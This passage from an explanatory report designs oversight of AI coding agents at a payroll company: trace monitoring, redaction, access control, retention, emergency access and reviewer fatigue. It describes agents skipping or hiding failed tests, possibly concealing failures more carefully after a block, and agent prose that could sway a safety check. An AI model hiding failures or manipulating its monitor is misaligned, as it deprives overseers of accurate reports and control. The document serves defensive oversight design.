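| Peer agent | The other agent's task, the files it will edit, and the tests it has run | Before and during shared work | Until the job ends | Team lead, through a fixed form |

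The engineer gets the redacted trace because a summary might leave out the remark about the rounding test. A clerk has less use for the trace, which could describe the company's software or mention another client. Reviewing agents count as monitors, so the last row does not apply to them.

### How the company protects a trace

The agent's session on the rounding error would pass through the system like this:

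1. The monitor reads the raw trace as the agent writes it and flags the remark about skipping the test.
2. Before anything reaches storage, a filter replaces the database password with the label "database password 1" and tells the security team to change the password. The label lets a later reader see where the agent used the same password again.
3. The system encrypts the redacted trace with a key that opens only this session. The storage team holds the file and the compliance office runs the key server, so neither can read the trace alone.
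4. A reviewer picks up the flag. The key server checks that the flag belongs to this session, releases the key for an hour, and records the reviewer's name, the time and the reason in a log that the reviewer cannot change.
5. When the trace expires, the key server destroys the key. Any forgotten backup of the file then becomes unreadable too.

The fourth step applies a need-to-know rule, under which people can open only what their current task requires. Microsoft has a similar rule for the AI models it hosts. Its reviewers can see customers' prompts and responses only if the monitoring system has flagged them or they are part of a suspicious pattern. Reviewers look up individual requests by number from secured computers, and a team manager approves access when they need it. This prevents a curious reviewer from browsing a customer's conversations.

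Developers differ on whether their staff should read customers' text. Under one arrangement, called Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep text that its classifiers flag and have people review it. Under another, it stores encrypted records but doesn't let people review them unless the law requires it. The payroll company needs people to decide whether a skipped test was reasonable, but they can be its own employees.

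The people whose data is in a trace could also see who has read it. Norwegian patients have the right to know who has accessed their medical records, and UNN's *Access to patient records* explains how to look this up online. Anthropic lets eligible organizations add logging of access to their retained data. The payroll company could give each client a monthly list of the sessions the company's staff had opened and why.

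#### How long to keep traces

OpenAI and Anthropic usually keep data for 30 days, which is awkward for payroll. If an agent introduces an error on the first of the month, employees may notice only when their payslips arrive four weeks later, and the trace could disappear before anyone investigates. The company could keep sessions that changed payroll code for 45 days and all others for seven.

If one session in ten changes payroll code, the store would hold 1,000 × 45 + 9,000 × 7 = 108,000 traces at a time, compared with 450,000 if the company kept everything for 45 days. With the smaller store, the company could no longer read most of the earlier sessions in an attack spread over several weeks, although it would still have the monitor's flags. Reviewers would keep flagged traces until they closed the case.

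#### Emergency access

Suppose a client calls on Saturday night to say that a stranger has its payroll file, and the monitor has flagged nothing. The reviewer on call should first stop the agent, which doesn't require reading its reasoning. The reviewer and a manager from another team can then jointly open the client's recent sessions for two hours. Each writes down a reason, and the compliance officer checks both reasons the next working day.

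Hospitals call this "break-the-glass" access. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* lists the usual conditions as a mandatory justification, automatic logging and a later review. Hospital staff can often authorize themselves, since a patient might die while they look for a colleague. A payroll company can usually wait ten minutes for a second person's approval once it has stopped the agent.

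Stopping the agent first matters because agents work faster than committees. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) warns that companies did not design two-person approval for software that finishes testing before two people can arrange a meeting.

### How much people would have to read

The figures in this calculation are assumptions. Of the 10,000 sessions a day, two are harmful, meaning the agent does something a person would need to stop or repair. The monitor catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

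- Correct flags: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 a day
- False flags: 9,998 × 0.005 ≈ 50 a day
- Total: about 52 a day

People would therefore open about 0.5% of the traces, and only one flag in 29, or about 3.5%, would be real. That proportion is plausible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded them again and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions where people approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those where an automated check did.

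The workload depends on how much of each trace people read. A trace of 20,000 tokens is roughly 15,000 words, or an hour's reading, so reading 52 complete traces would take six or seven people a full day. If reviewers start with the flagged passage and settle a typical case in ten minutes, the total falls below nine hours.

Now suppose that the monitor can read only summaries and catches 70% of harmful sessions, with the same rate of false flags.

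| | Monitor reads raw traces | Monitor reads summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a day | About 52 | About 51 |
| Harmful sessions it catches a day | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Harmful sessions it misses a year | 73 | 219 |
| Raw traces the monitor reads a day | 10,000 | 0 |
| Redacted traces people open a day | About 52 | About 51, or none if reviewers also get only summaries |

Limiting the monitor to summaries hardly reduces what people read, because nearly all of the flags are false either way. It keeps 10,000 raw traces a day from the monitor, but the monitor misses 146 more cases a year. That looks like a bad choice if the monitor runs on the same protected system as the agent, stores no text and can send out only flags. It would look better if an outside company ran the monitor on its own servers.

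The comparison depends heavily on the assumed gap between 90% and 70%, and one real system gives some reason to doubt it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the check behind auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but none of the agent's prose. Anthropic removed the prose so that the agent could not use it to influence the check into making a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and tool results, the check got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic also says that monitoring the reasoning could catch a model whose actions look harmless, so it regards the two methods as complementary. This is why the payroll company's monitor evaluates the actions before it reads the trace.

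The company can measure the gap by planting 200 harmful sessions in a test environment and running both monitors on them. At the assumed rates, one would catch about 180 and the other about 140, a difference too large to be chance. Reading ordinary traces at random would not work, because reviewers who opened 50 unflagged traces a day would find a harmful one about once in 1,000 days.

The rate of false flags may be harder to achieve than it sounds, because an agent takes many actions in a session and each one could be wrongly flagged. Anthropic's check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from its own staff, and missed 17% of 52 real harmful ones. If the check examined 46 actions in a session, the average number of tool calls that Richards and colleagues found in logged sessions, and its mistakes were independent, about one harmless session in six would contain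 a false flag. Anthropic's system skips low-risk actions such as reading files, so fewer of its sessions should contain one. At Gusto, a real payroll company, about 10% of sessions included a block, though some of those blocks were presumably justified.

At that rate, the company would have 1,000 sessions a day to review instead of 52. Anthropic avoids most of this work by telling the agent when an action is blocked, and the agent usually finds a safer way to continue. The system brings in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The payroll company could handle minor flags the same way and send people only the repeated or serious ones. A flag for hiding a failed test should always go to a person, because the agent might respond to a block by hiding the failure more carefully.

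### When the log store becomes the target

The company collects traces to catch intruders, but the stored traces are also a new target for theft. Microsoft describes malware called "s1ngularity" that took over AI command-line tools on its victims' computers and used them to search for secrets. It leaked about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims. A store of unredacted traces would save such an attacker much of the search, because the secrets would already be in one place.

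Removing secrets before storage limits the damage, though any filter will miss some. Separate key holders help against a dishonest administrator or a stolen backup, but less against someone who takes over a reviewer's account, since the key server will treat that person as the reviewer.

The first sign of misuse would probably appear in the log of readings. The company expects about 52 openings a day in response to flags, plus whatever engineers open from their own sessions. If one reviewer's account suddenly opens 400 traces, or requests sessions in numerical order, the key server should stop releasing keys until somebody has spoken to the reviewer. The company can also plant a few fake passwords in the store. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use them, so an attempt to log in with one would show that someone had copied a trace.

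The company's expiry dates and reading log don't cover copies of traces outside the store. An engineer might paste a trace into a bug report, or a team might send every trace to a debugging service that keeps it for a year. The company should search for such copies regularly.

### When reviewers approve by habit

A reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right more than 96% of the time, so the temptation to stop reading is strong. Programmers who supervise coding agents seem to give in to it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests.

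Anthropic also tested how much attention people pay to permission requests. It had 1,053 paid professional testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for auto mode, and the testers may have cared less about the consequences because they were not working on their own projects.

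Dedicated reviewers should do better than people interrupted in the middle of another job. But if the payroll company's reviewers recognized only 13.6% of the real flags, the scheme would deal with about 12% of harmful sessions with a monitor that caught 90% of them, and only 13.6% with a monitor that caught them all.

The signs of inattentive review are easy to measure. Reviewers start closing cases in seconds, write the same note each time, or stop asking for more of the trace. The most direct test is to add a few invented harmful sessions to the queue each week and count how many each reviewer dismisses. Adding these sessions also gives reviewers more real decisions to make, which may keep them alert.

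Dividing the 52 flags among four reviewers would give each about 13 a day, far fewer than the 50 after which Anthropic's testers did worst. Asking reviewers for fewer, larger decisions may also help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. A reviewer who considers a whole incident at once probably has more reason to think than one who clicks through its steps, though the difference in rejection rates may only mean that plans need changing more often.

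### When the emergency route becomes routine

Hospitals have dealt with this failure for decades. Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital whose staff could bypass the normal limits on patient records. Staff used the bypass too often, and in too many parts of the hospital, for it to count as an exception. The logs were so large, and so many of the stated reasons were uninformative, that nobody could realistically check the logs for misuse.

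*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of users, authorized themselves to open patient records. They opened about half of 100,000 records this way. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, found that Norwegian health workers still relied heavily on exceptions to the ordinary access rules, which did not fit the way they treated patients. Nobody systematically followed up the long logs that resulted.

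These staff were mostly trying to do their jobs. Nurses bypass the controls on automated medicine cabinets for similar reasons, including queues, poor training and confusion about which overrides the rules permit, according to the review *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*. An engineer at the payroll company might need a colleague's trace every time the colleague is on holiday, and will declare an emergency if that is the only way to get it.

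The company should therefore count emergency openings each month and read the reasons given. Warning signs include a rising total, the same few names recurring, and vague reasons such as "urgent" or "needed for work". If engineers keep using the emergency route to cover for absent colleagues, the company should let a team lead reassign sessions so that they no longer need it. Røstad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons in the hospital's log were a useful starting point for this kind of change to the access rules.

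Some people will still read traces out of curiosity, but a quick warning can deter them from doing it again. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied 444 employees of a large medical centre who had opened patients' records without permission. About half received an email that night saying that the system had identified them and that such access violated privacy. Over the seven months of the study, 2% of those who received the email did it again, compared with 40% of those who didn't. The study covered only one medical centre, and employees might take less notice of such emails once they became common. The payroll company's key server already records every opening, so it could send a similar email whenever someone opened a trace without a matching flag or an approved emergency.
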